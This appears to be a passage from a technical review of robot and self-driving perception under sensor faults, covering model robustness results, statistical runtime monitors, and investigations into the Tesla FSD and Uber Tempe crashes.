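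How engineers choose the disturbances also matters. When Guo and colleagues picked them at random, without the rest of their method, average success over all 17 disturbances was 61.8%, below the original π0's 62.6%. Success with disturbed images improved, but success with confusing instructions fell from 79.2% to 56.7%.

### Changing the network instead of the data

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that no training set can contain every disturbance, so they change the part of the network that passes image information to the language model. In most vision-language-action models, this part is a small network that passes on noise along with everything else.

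Their replacement works on channels, the separate features that the vision network measures at every position in the image. It calculates how strongly each pair of channels varies together across the image and turns the result into a gate between 0 and 1. The idea is that channels describing the same object rise and fall together, while random noise in one channel is unrelated to the others, so the gates can hold it back. With $X$ for the image features, $Q$ and $V$ for two learned transformations of them, and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the output is

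$$Z = \text{MLP}(X) + \tanh(\lambda)\, V\,\sigma(\tau\, Q^{\top} X)$$

The first term is the usual small network, which keeps the fine detail a robot needs for precise movements. The second term adds the filtered features, with $\lambda$ setting its strength and $\tau$ setting the sharpness of the gates.

Fu and colleagues trained StableVLA with ordinary cropping and small colour changes, but none of the 19 kinds of image damage in their test. The table averages success over four groups of simulated tasks at the three highest of five severity levels.

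| Model | Undamaged | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 97% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 87% | 79% | 63% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 86% | 75% | 59% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96% | 77% | 58% | 40% |
| OpenVLA | 70% | 30% | 19% | 10% |

Fu and colleagues modified VLA-Adapter, so their new design appears to add 27 points at the highest level without any training on damaged images. This is the best evidence among these studies for protection against unforeseen damage, but the explanation for it is less convincing. By the formula, a channel unrelated to the others gets a gate of one half, which lets much of its noise through, although the derivation in the appendix includes a learned threshold that could lower the gate. Also, on the tasks that involve picking out objects, the largest gains at level 3 came with blur, which is not random noise. Success with motion blur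 rose from 11.6% to 98.2%, while success with random noise was already 97.2% without the new part.

The averages also hide sudden drops from one level to the next. These are StableVLA's results on the same object tasks:

| Damage to the image | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Spatter | 98.2% | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| Low contrast | 99.0% | 98.4% | 78.6% |
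| Random noise | 95.4% | 85.0% | 64.8% |
| Motion blur | 98.2% | 72.0% | 27.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 84.4% | 45.4% | 2.4% |

An engineer who tested motion blur only up to level 3 would have seen almost no failures, but at level 5 the robot fails nearly three-quarters of the time. A good result at one strength is therefore weak evidence of how the robot will perform at a higher one, even for a kind of damage the engineer foresaw.

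### Dirt on a real lens

Most of these tests use computer-generated damage, but Fu and colleagues also put oil or a plastic cover on the camera lens of a real two-armed robot. The robot attempted each of four tasks, including pouring water and packing a doll into a box, ten times per condition. They report how far each model's success fell, and StableVLA's fell least on average in every task. The results look different when one calculates how often the robot succeeded.

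| Model | Clean lens | Oil | Plastic cover | Digital blur | Digital noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 57% | 21% |
| StableVLA | 60% | 50% | 47.5% | 47% | 33% |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 35% | 20% | 23% | 8% |

With oil on the lens, π0.5 completed 25 of 40 attempts and StableVLA completed 20. With the plastic cover, π0.5 completed 21 and StableVLA 19. These differences are too small to show which model is better on a dirty lens, but they give no reason to prefer StableVLA there. StableVLA was clearly ahead only under digital noise. π0.5 also lost about three times as many successes to digital noise as to oil, so an engineer who tested only with noise would have misjudged both how much oil harms performance and how the two models compare on an oily lens.

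Guo and colleagues also tested RobustVLA on a real arm, but they created the sensor faults in software, disturbing the camera images in the same ways as in the simulation.

Some evidence supports using simulated damage as a substitute for real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares networks that label every part of a street scene. Networks that did well on artificially damaged pictures also tended to do well on pictures taken in difficult real conditions, and the paper concludes that researchers need not collect such pictures. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) contains the same analysis and names some of the real conditions: night, snow and fog. These all change the scene, not the camera itself. A strong correlation also means only that simulated damage ranks the networks correctly. A robot's designer needs to know how much real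 damage lowers performance, and that amount may differ from the drop under simulated damage.

### More data or a longer list

These failures may partly reflect a shortage of varied training data. The failures with moved cameras became much less severe when Fei and colleagues trained a model on moved cameras. π0.5, trained on a wide mixture of robot and web data, kept the largest share of its success in Chen and colleagues' test and, without a special filter, came close to StableVLA in simulation. The newest models learn from even more varied robots. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements between robots with different bodies and sensors without special training for each one. Parada (2026) presents its successor as more dexterous, reliable and safe, and according to the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it can control any type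 of robot. A model that works with many camera arrangements has probably learned to depend less on any one of them. But moving to a new robot is a planned change, which engineers can test first. A lens can get dirty during a task without warning, and general claims about reliability don't show how much success a model keeps when that happens.

*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) measures this more directly, using a driving model trained with damaged images. The model's score fell only slightly, from 91.3 out of 100 on undamaged images to 90.8 on average with five main kinds of damage and 89.7 with seven kinds that were absent from training. However, versions without the full training method scored up to 90.5 with the five main kinds, so most of the resilience must have come from something else.

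Training on more ordinary demonstrations helps, but the gains shrink. On one of their real-arm tasks, Guo and colleagues trained π0 on 25, 50 and then 100 demonstrations, and its success rate under disturbance rose from 37.5% to 60% and then to 65%. RobustVLA reached 92.5% with 25 demonstrations because its training included disturbances like those in the test.

A pessimist would reply that each study measures protection against disturbances its authors chose. The lists are also narrower than their labels suggest. In *LIBERO-Plus*, "sensor noise" means fog, three kinds of blur, and the distortion from looking through textured glass, with no random noise or dead pixels. None of the 22 disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR* is a slow drift or a replacement camera with different colours. Methods that repair or reject bad images, such as Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues' restoring network and PROOF's gate,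 also depend on the kinds of damage included in their training.

The evidence so far suggests that varied training gives little protection against faults nobody foresaw. Gains are large when training included the same kind of disturbance but otherwise mostly a few points, with StableVLA's simulated results as the main exception. Engineers can still close the gap for any fault they think of by adding training data, and they will learn of more faults as robots break in new ways. To estimate the protection against unforeseen faults, a designer can leave one known kind of fault out of training at a time and test the robot on it. If a robot trained on blur, noise and moved cameras fails when tested with dead pixels, its designer has no reason to expect it to handle an unforeseen fault any better.

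## Can a robot tell that its sensors have changed?

If dirt lowers the corridor robot's readings by 4, a blocked corridor produces the same readings that a clear one did when the sensor was clean. The robot therefore drives into about 80% of the obstacles it meets. No test can detect the dirt from a single reading taken in front of an obstacle, but a reading from a clear corridor can reveal it, because readings there now centre on −4, a value that a clean sensor almost never produces.

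A drop of 2 is harder to see in any one reading, but it shows in the average of many. With a clean sensor and half the corridors blocked, readings average 2 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2.24 (a variance of 1 from noise plus 4 from the difference between clear and blocked corridors). To detect a drop of $\delta$, the robot needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

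independent readings, where $z_\alpha$ sets how rare false alarms are and $z_\beta$ how reliably the test detects a real drop. A false-alarm rate of 0.13% corresponds to $z_\alpha = 3$ and a detection rate of 90% to $z_\beta = 1.28$, which gives 23 readings. The robot would average its readings from 23 corridors and raise an alarm if the result was below 0.60. By then it would probably have had an accident. With the dirty sensor it has a collision in one corridor in 16, so the chance of at least one in 23 corridors is 77%.

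Taking more pictures of the same corridor doesn't speed this up, because consecutive frames are not independent. With a clean sensor, 23 frames of one clear corridor average about 0, so the test would raise a false alarm almost every time. If consecutive readings have correlation $\rho$, $n$ readings give only about as much information as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.9$, the robot would need about 440 readings instead of 23.

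The average also falls when fewer corridors are blocked. If the share of blocked corridors drops from 50% to 25% while the sensor stays clean, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.13% to 17%. If the share drops to 10%, the false-alarm rate rises to 73%.

The robot can avoid this problem by comparing its sensor with something that doesn't depend on the corridor, such as a second sensor or the dock. The table shows how many readings the robot needs to detect a drop of 2 at the same error rates.

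| What the robot averages | Standard deviation | Readings needed | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from different corridors | 2.24 | 23 | A change in how many corridors are blocked |
| Difference from a second, clean sensor | 1.41 | 10 | The same dirt on both sensors |
| Readings at a dock with a clear view | 1 | 5 | An object left in front of the dock |

The last two tests also work with repeated readings in one place, if the noise is independent. When two sensors disagree, engineers need a third to tell which one is wrong.

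### Scoring a single picture

Many robots have no second camera with the same view, so most detectors for images calculate a score from each picture and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of these detectors. Three common kinds base the score on the network's confidence, the picture's distance from the training data, or the error in rebuilding the picture.

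**Low confidence.** The robot raises an alarm when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. A variant uses the energy of the class scores $z_k$, which is higher for unfamiliar inputs:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Scores of 10 and 5 give the same softmax confidence, 99.3%, as scores of 1 and −4, but their energies are about −10 and −1. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the scores, which softmax discards.

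**Distance in feature space.** A trained network turns each picture into a list of numbers $f$, its features. The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how far they lie from the training average $\mu$, allowing for how the features usually vary together (their covariance matrix $\Sigma$):

$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. A picture in which both are one standard deviation above average has a distance of about 1. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is about 4.5, because that combination was rare in training.

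**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from that code. It learns to rebuild pictures like those in its training data well, so a large error $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$ between the picture $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$ suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues note that this measure is less accurate near the edge of the training data.

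None of these scores would flag a reading of 0 from the corridor robot's dirty sensor, because 0 was an ordinary reading when the sensor was clean.

Real camera changes usually leave more of a trace than that. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues tested whether detectors can detect this trace. They displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lights on and off, varying the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 pictures. They then checked whether five detectors accepted the pictures that a network classified correctly and rejected those it got wrong.

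Plain softmax confidence, the oldest of the five detectors, separated the network's right answers from its wrong ones more clearly than ViM, one of the newest. ViM accepted many misclassified pictures, especially at settings where the network got nearly everything wrong, but it was the best of the five at detecting kinds of object the network had never seen. Baek and colleagues suggest that researchers have made detectors better at handling new objects but worse at handling changed cameras. Hodge and colleagues describe another comparison in which no detector was best on all datasets and models. Softmax confidence again did best overall, although it is often overconfident.

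ImageNet-ES also casts doubt on substituting simulated damage for real changes. Adding two advanced kinds of digital alteration to a network's training raised its accuracy on digitally damaged pictures from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on real captures from 50.4% to 49.1%. A network trained with real captures instead of digital alterations reached 55.8% on new real captures.

A robot that detects a change in its sensors could sometimes correct it by adjusting the camera. In tests on photographs of a screen, one small network classified 51.4% of the pictures correctly with automatic exposure and 83.8% with the best manual setting. Some pictures taken at the best settings look so washed out that a person can hardly tell what they show, so an operator checking them by eye could misjudge which ones the network can use. The tests did not include dirty lenses or knocked cameras, and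 photographs of a screen lack the shadows and reflections of real objects.

### Testing for a change over time

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single sample cannot show that the distribution has shifted, since it may be a rare event. The paper's test uses a series of samples and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

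A small neural network receives two pictures, one from before the robot went into service and one from its latest run, and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than a coin toss. The test keeps a running value that starts at 1 and, after $n$ guesses of which $S_n$ were right, equals

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

Each right guess multiplies the value by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These factors average 1, so while the guesses are coin tosses, the expected next value equals the current one. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The robot raises its alarm when the value reaches 100, which takes at least 13 right guesses. By a theorem called Doob's inequality, if the guesses remain coin tosses, the chance that the value ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

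Luo, Sinha and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They used only one picture from each run, because pictures from the same run are too closely related to count as separate evidence. When dusk fell gradually, their test raised the alarm after 14 runs on average. An earlier martingale test took 161 runs and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. Their test detected a tilted camera after 22 runs. It raised two false alarms in 300 trials with no change.

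The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed changes. By the formula, the value grows in the long run only if more than 62% of the guesses are right. A slight change that the network recognises 60% of the time would probably go unnoticed unless the network learned to recognise it better as it kept training on new pictures.

Twenty-two runs is also a long time to drive with a tilted camera. Luo, Sinha and colleagues point out that a fleet can collect the evidence faster, because each robot's run counts as a separate sample. This helps when a change affects every robot, as nightfall does, but not when one robot's lens gets dirty.

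An alarm from such a test doesn't show whether the sensor or the world has changed. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish the two by running one martingale on the camera pictures and another on the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline. They expect a failing camera to change the pictures but not how the aircraft moves, whereas a new airport should change both. In simulation, their method detected a noisy camera after 15 runs on average and a new airport after 22, and identified the right cause every time.

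Knowing the cause helped a great deal. The table shows the error in the estimated position and heading, which was 0.17 before the change.

| Response | Noisy camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain on all data equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Retrain with more weight on recent data | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Replace the camera | 0.175 | 0.759 |

However, a bad sensor eventually changes a robot's behaviour. In another experiment, Hindy and colleagues found that camera noise set off the picture monitor after 16 runs and the other monitor after 26, so their diagnosis relies on which alarm comes first. Relying on that order would be risky for the corridor robot. Dirt lowers the share of corridors at which it stops from 60% to 44%, and a fall in the share of blocked corridors to about 30% would have the same effect. Both monitors would eventually raise an alarm in either case.

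### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Any detector needs a threshold, and conformal prediction can choose one with a guaranteed error rate using very few examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses it to limit how often a warning system misses a dangerous situation.

Suppose engineers have recorded 29 dangerous situations and given each a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. In a new situation, the system issues a warning unless the score is higher than all 29. It misses a dangerous situation only when that situation scores as safer than every recorded one. If the new dangerous situation and the 29 recorded ones are all equally likely to have the highest score, the chance of a miss is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. This guarantee holds even if the scores come from a poor model, but a poor model causes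 more needless warnings.

In general, with $m$ recorded dangerous situations, the system counts how many have a lower score than the new one. Leaving aside ties, it warns if

$$\frac{\text{number with a lower score} + 1}{m+1} \le 1 - \varepsilon$$

and misses at most a share $\varepsilon + 1/(m+1)$ of dangerous situations. To keep misses below 5%, Luo, Zhao and colleagues recommend about 30 examples. The standard statistical bound they compare it with would require about 600 for 95% confidence.

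On recorded drives with 50 to 70 dangerous examples, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee and fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning. A version for a robot gripper missed 5% of failed grasps, as intended, but warned needlessly about 11% of good ones. Allowing it to miss 10% reduced needless warnings to 4%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. A change in how often danger occurs does not break this condition, because the threshold depends only on the dangerous examples. The corridor robot's guarantee therefore still holds if fewer corridors are blocked.

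A sensor change breaks the guarantee. Suppose the corridor robot records 29 readings from blocked corridors with a clean sensor and stops unless a new reading is lower than all of them. While the sensor stays clean, the robot misses 3.3% of obstacles. After dirt lowers the readings by 2, they no longer come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the robot misses about 49%. It could restore the guarantee by recording about 30 blocked corridors with the dirty sensor, but it would first have to detect that the sensor was dirty.

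Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is less reassuring to a fleet owner than to a single driver. Luo, Zhao and colleagues explain that it limits the chance of a miss in each dangerous situation but allows misses to occur together. For example, a warning system could have a 5% miss rate if it failed in every car on one foggy day in 20 and worked perfectly on the rest. The researchers found little sign of such clustering in their driving data.

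### Learning to recognise failure

The detectors described so far can be built without any recordings of a robot failing, apart from the conformal thresholds. Another approach is to record successful and failed attempts and train a probe, a small program that reads the internal signals $h_t$ of the robot's network at each moment and outputs a risk score. The simplest kind is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_t + b)}}$$

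where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

Mahato and Ren trained such a probe on OpenVLA with part of the camera image covered. Within failed attempts, it distinguished the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972, far higher than the AUROC for the instability of the robot's movements. The AUROC fell to 0.689 when they shifted the image instead of covering part of it and used the same probe without retraining.

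Both figures probably overstate the probe's performance, because the training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe may also have learned to recognise how far the task had progressed, which would help it predict failures because they tend to come late. Despite its high AUROC, the probe raised too many warnings to be practical. With the threshold set so that 95% of undisturbed steps fell below it, the probe raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per undisturbed attempt, so a robot that called for help each time would need almost constant supervision.

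Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, combine a probe with conformal prediction. They build on SAFE, an earlier detector that raises an alarm when the risk score exceeds a threshold that changes during the task:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q_\alpha$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the typical score of successful attempts at time $t$, and $q_\alpha$ is a margin chosen from recorded attempts. SAFECAST trains the probe and chooses the margin using additional attempts with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine settings of $\alpha$, including scores for a detector that always predicts failure.

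| Robot model | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. But with π0 on the real arm, predicting failure every time got a much higher F1 score than either method, which shows how far the detector was from reliable. Always predicting failure can get a high F1 score when failures are common, even though it isn't useful.

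The added attempts make the recorded data more like the conditions in use, a sensible way to reduce the damage when exchangeability fails. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding them doesn't restore the formal guarantee, and that detection may get worse under changes they did not include. Their main categories of change do not include dirty, drifting or replaced sensors.

### Unfamiliar input or coming failure

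Researchers disagree about what a robot should try to detect. A detector of unfamiliar input can raise an alarm about a harmless change. Mahato and Ren also changed the colours of OpenVLA's camera image, at the same nominal strength as the other disturbances, and the change caused no failures in 100 attempts. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as "unsafe", since a robot can often handle an unfamiliar situation.

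Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, therefore ignore the input and monitor how well the robot does its job. They train it in a way that guarantees, with high confidence, an upper limit on its average cost under the training conditions, where each attempt costs between 0 and 1. If its average cost over $n$ new attempts exceeds that limit by $\tau$, the chance of doing so badly under conditions no harder than training is at most

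$$e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

Suppose a robot arm is guaranteed to fail at most 10% of its grasps, and it fails five of the next ten. Then $\tau$ is 0.4 and the chance of this many failures under the original conditions is at most 4%, so the conditions have probably become harder.

One detector monitored a robot arm that had learned to grasp mugs in simulation. When the real arm was given bowls instead, the detector raised an alarm after three attempts. It raised none for new mugs placed as in training. In simulated drone flights, detectors based on the network's scores recognised harmful changes about as well as this one, but they also raised alarms about harmless changes. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a related monitor for cars, which looks for errors in predicting other road users' movements that would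 be harmful.

Dropping a bowl does little harm, but the corridor robot's evidence would be collisions. If a collision counts as a loss of 1 and a needless stop as 0.01, this bound needs about 400 decisions with the dirty sensor to bring the chance below 5%, and the robot would have about 25 collisions during those decisions. A test designed for rare events would react much sooner, because a robot with a clean sensor collides only about once in 2,500 decisions, but the test would still need at least one collision.

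Luo, Sinha and colleagues make a similar argument for monitoring the input. Performance can stay normal while a fault develops and then collapse, as when a bolt slowly loosens until it falls out. A robot may also compensate for small errors, which hides them until several have built up. In a test with a real robot that docks by camera, they covered the docking target with one more white strip after each run. Their alarm came on run 21, whereas a monitor that counted failed dockings could not have detected the problem until run 30, when the robot first failed.

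Each side has good arguments against the other, and a sensor change can make both methods fail. If a familiar reading now means something different, a detector for unfamiliar input raises no alarm, and a probe inside the same network receives only the signals that the misleading reading produces. For a slowly developing fault, monitoring the input is better, because false alarms usually do less harm than waiting for failures. Where failures are frequent and do little harm, as in grasping, counting them is simpler and avoids alarms about harmless changes. For a robot like the one in the corridor, taking five readings at the dock works better than either method.

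Hodge and colleagues find that few researchers have tested detectors in safety-critical settings, and that most researchers study how unfamiliar data affects one component rather than the whole robot. They also warn that a detector can be right 99% of the time and still be unsafe. Most of its alarms can also be false. If a sensor fault appears in one run in 1,000, a detector that catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal runs will give about ten false alarms for each real one.

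## What caution costs, and what its absence costs

For the corridor robot, a needless stop is only a hundredth as bad as a collision, so the robot can tolerate many false alarms. A car on a fast road has less room for error whether it brakes or keeps going. If it drives on with blinded cameras, it may hit the car ahead, and if it brakes for no reason, the car behind may hit it. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated Tesla for both kinds of error.

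### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras, while a person supervises. When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the cameras' pictures and warn the driver. This software is a runtime monitor, and its fallback is the driver. Fog affects the pictures in a similar way to a sensor change, even though the sensor itself stays the same.

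NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

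An alert that late doesn't give the driver enough time to stop. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 104 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

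In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by 12 August. NHTSA asks for the tests behind the photon-counting method, and for the times between the view becoming obscured, the system detecting it, the alert and the handover to the driver. It suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

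It also asks which updates since April 2023 reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections. Raising a threshold would lead to more missed detections, as it does for the corridor robot. Better software can reduce both errors, so the answer depends on how Tesla made the change.

The investigation was still open on 5 December 2026, judging by a Chinese article of that date, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). The article is labelled as written by AI from public information, so it is weak evidence of anything beyond the investigation's status. NHTSA still called the defect "alleged" in its July letter.

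Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are weak evidence of how dangerous FSD is in fog. People crash in fog too, and comparing them with FSD requires knowing the distance driven in such conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage, though not broken down by weather. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents. The documents are better evidence about the monitor, which warned too late or not at all in the reviewed crashes.

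### Braking for nothing

Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars made the opposite complaint, that their cars braked on open roads with nothing in front of them. NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022. The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints, although the closing document gives 314 for the same date. By May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, there were 758. The final total was about 25,900 for 695,000 vehicles, with duplicates removed and reports made to Tesla included.

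Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the end of the inquiry on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), gives the agency's reasons. A car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. It stayed in its lane and did not stop completely, and the driver usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions and concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low. Reports had also fallen, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA adds that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists.

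Some arithmetic shows why a brief slowdown is so much less dangerous than a stop. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but reacts $r$ seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by

$$\Delta v \cdot r$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed the front car loses. A loss of 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds use up 10 metres. At 65 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 29 metres and gets through with 19 to spare. If the front car brakes to a standstill, the gap would have to shrink by 44 metres, and the driver behind hits it.

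The fall in reports is harder to interpret. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, but NHTSA also found that complaints rose and fell with publicity, including news of its own inquiry. None of the 25,900 reports involved a collision, which is stronger evidence that the hazard was low. But it was low partly because drivers could see that the road was clear and pressed the accelerator, and a driverless car has nobody to do this.

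### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The crash is relevant to whether a robot behaves steadily from one moment to the next, rather than to sensor change, because the car's software reported no sensor failure and kept tracking the woman until the impact.

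To predict where an object would go, the software used the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
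| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between not moving and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved about 2 metres sideways between the first detection and the third row of the table. Software that kept her earlier positions could have projected another 6 metres of sideways movement before the car arrived, but Uber's software had just relabelled her and treated her as stationary.

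Steadier labels alone would not have saved her. Whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane like a car or a cyclist, so a permanent label of "vehicle" would probably have kept the prediction wrong. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to allow for people who cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, a later version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. That version included other changes too, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the positions helped.

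Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited a second before responding. Uber had programmed this delay for any situation that required very hard or abrupt braking, and the car did not alert its operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB it had worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software still didn't brake hard, because it was programmed to brake hard only when this could prevent the crash altogether. If the car had braked at once at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, with braking building up as quickly as Uber's revised, post-crash limits allowed, it would have hit at roughly 23 mph instead of 39 (ignoring any mechanical delay).

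The remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact.

Engineers had therefore weakened a protection because of worry about false alarms. This is a single case, and it concerns developers, so it doesn't show that drivers switch off systems that warn too often. The worry may also have been exaggerated, since Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

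### Adding radar or lidar

When the sun blinds a camera, no software can detect the car ahead from its images. Radar still can, because glare doesn't affect radio waves, and fog and dust weaken them much less than they weaken light. Lidar, like cameras, works less well in fog. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses all three sensors. Its engineering head, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net". Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, says that different sensors also protect the car when a leaf or a branch blocks a camera.

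Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because the ambiguity when they disagree adds more risk than the extra information removes. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a post quoted by Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, then gave it up because it judged that radar added more noise than signal.

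The answer to Musk's question depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose the corridor robot gets a second sensor as good as the first, with independent noise, and dirt then lowers one sensor's readings by 2.

| Rule | Needless stops on a clear way, all sensors clean | Obstacles missed, one sensor dirty | Expected loss (all clean / one dirty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, stop above 0.85 | 20% | 12.5% | 0.14 / 6.25 |
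| Two sensors, stop only if both are above 0.85 | 4% | 12.6% | 0.10 / 6.29 |
| Two sensors, stop if either is above 0.85 | 36% | 0.01% | 0.18 / 0.10 |
| Two sensors, stop if their average is above 1.42 | 2% | 1.3% | 0.02 / 0.65 |

If both sensors have to detect an obstacle before the robot stops, the second one gives no protection against dirt. If either can stop it, the robot misses one obstacle in 10,000 instead of one in eight and doesn't have to find out which sensor is at fault, but it stops more often when nothing is in the way. Averaging the two sensors' outputs, with the best threshold for two clean sensors, reduces both missed obstacles and unnecessary stops compared with a single sensor.

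All of this assumes the two sensors don't fail together. If the same dirt covers both, the averaging rule loses 10.4 per decision, worse than using a single dirty sensor, because its higher threshold relies on two good readings. So a second camera behind the same muddy windscreen is a poor substitute for radar.

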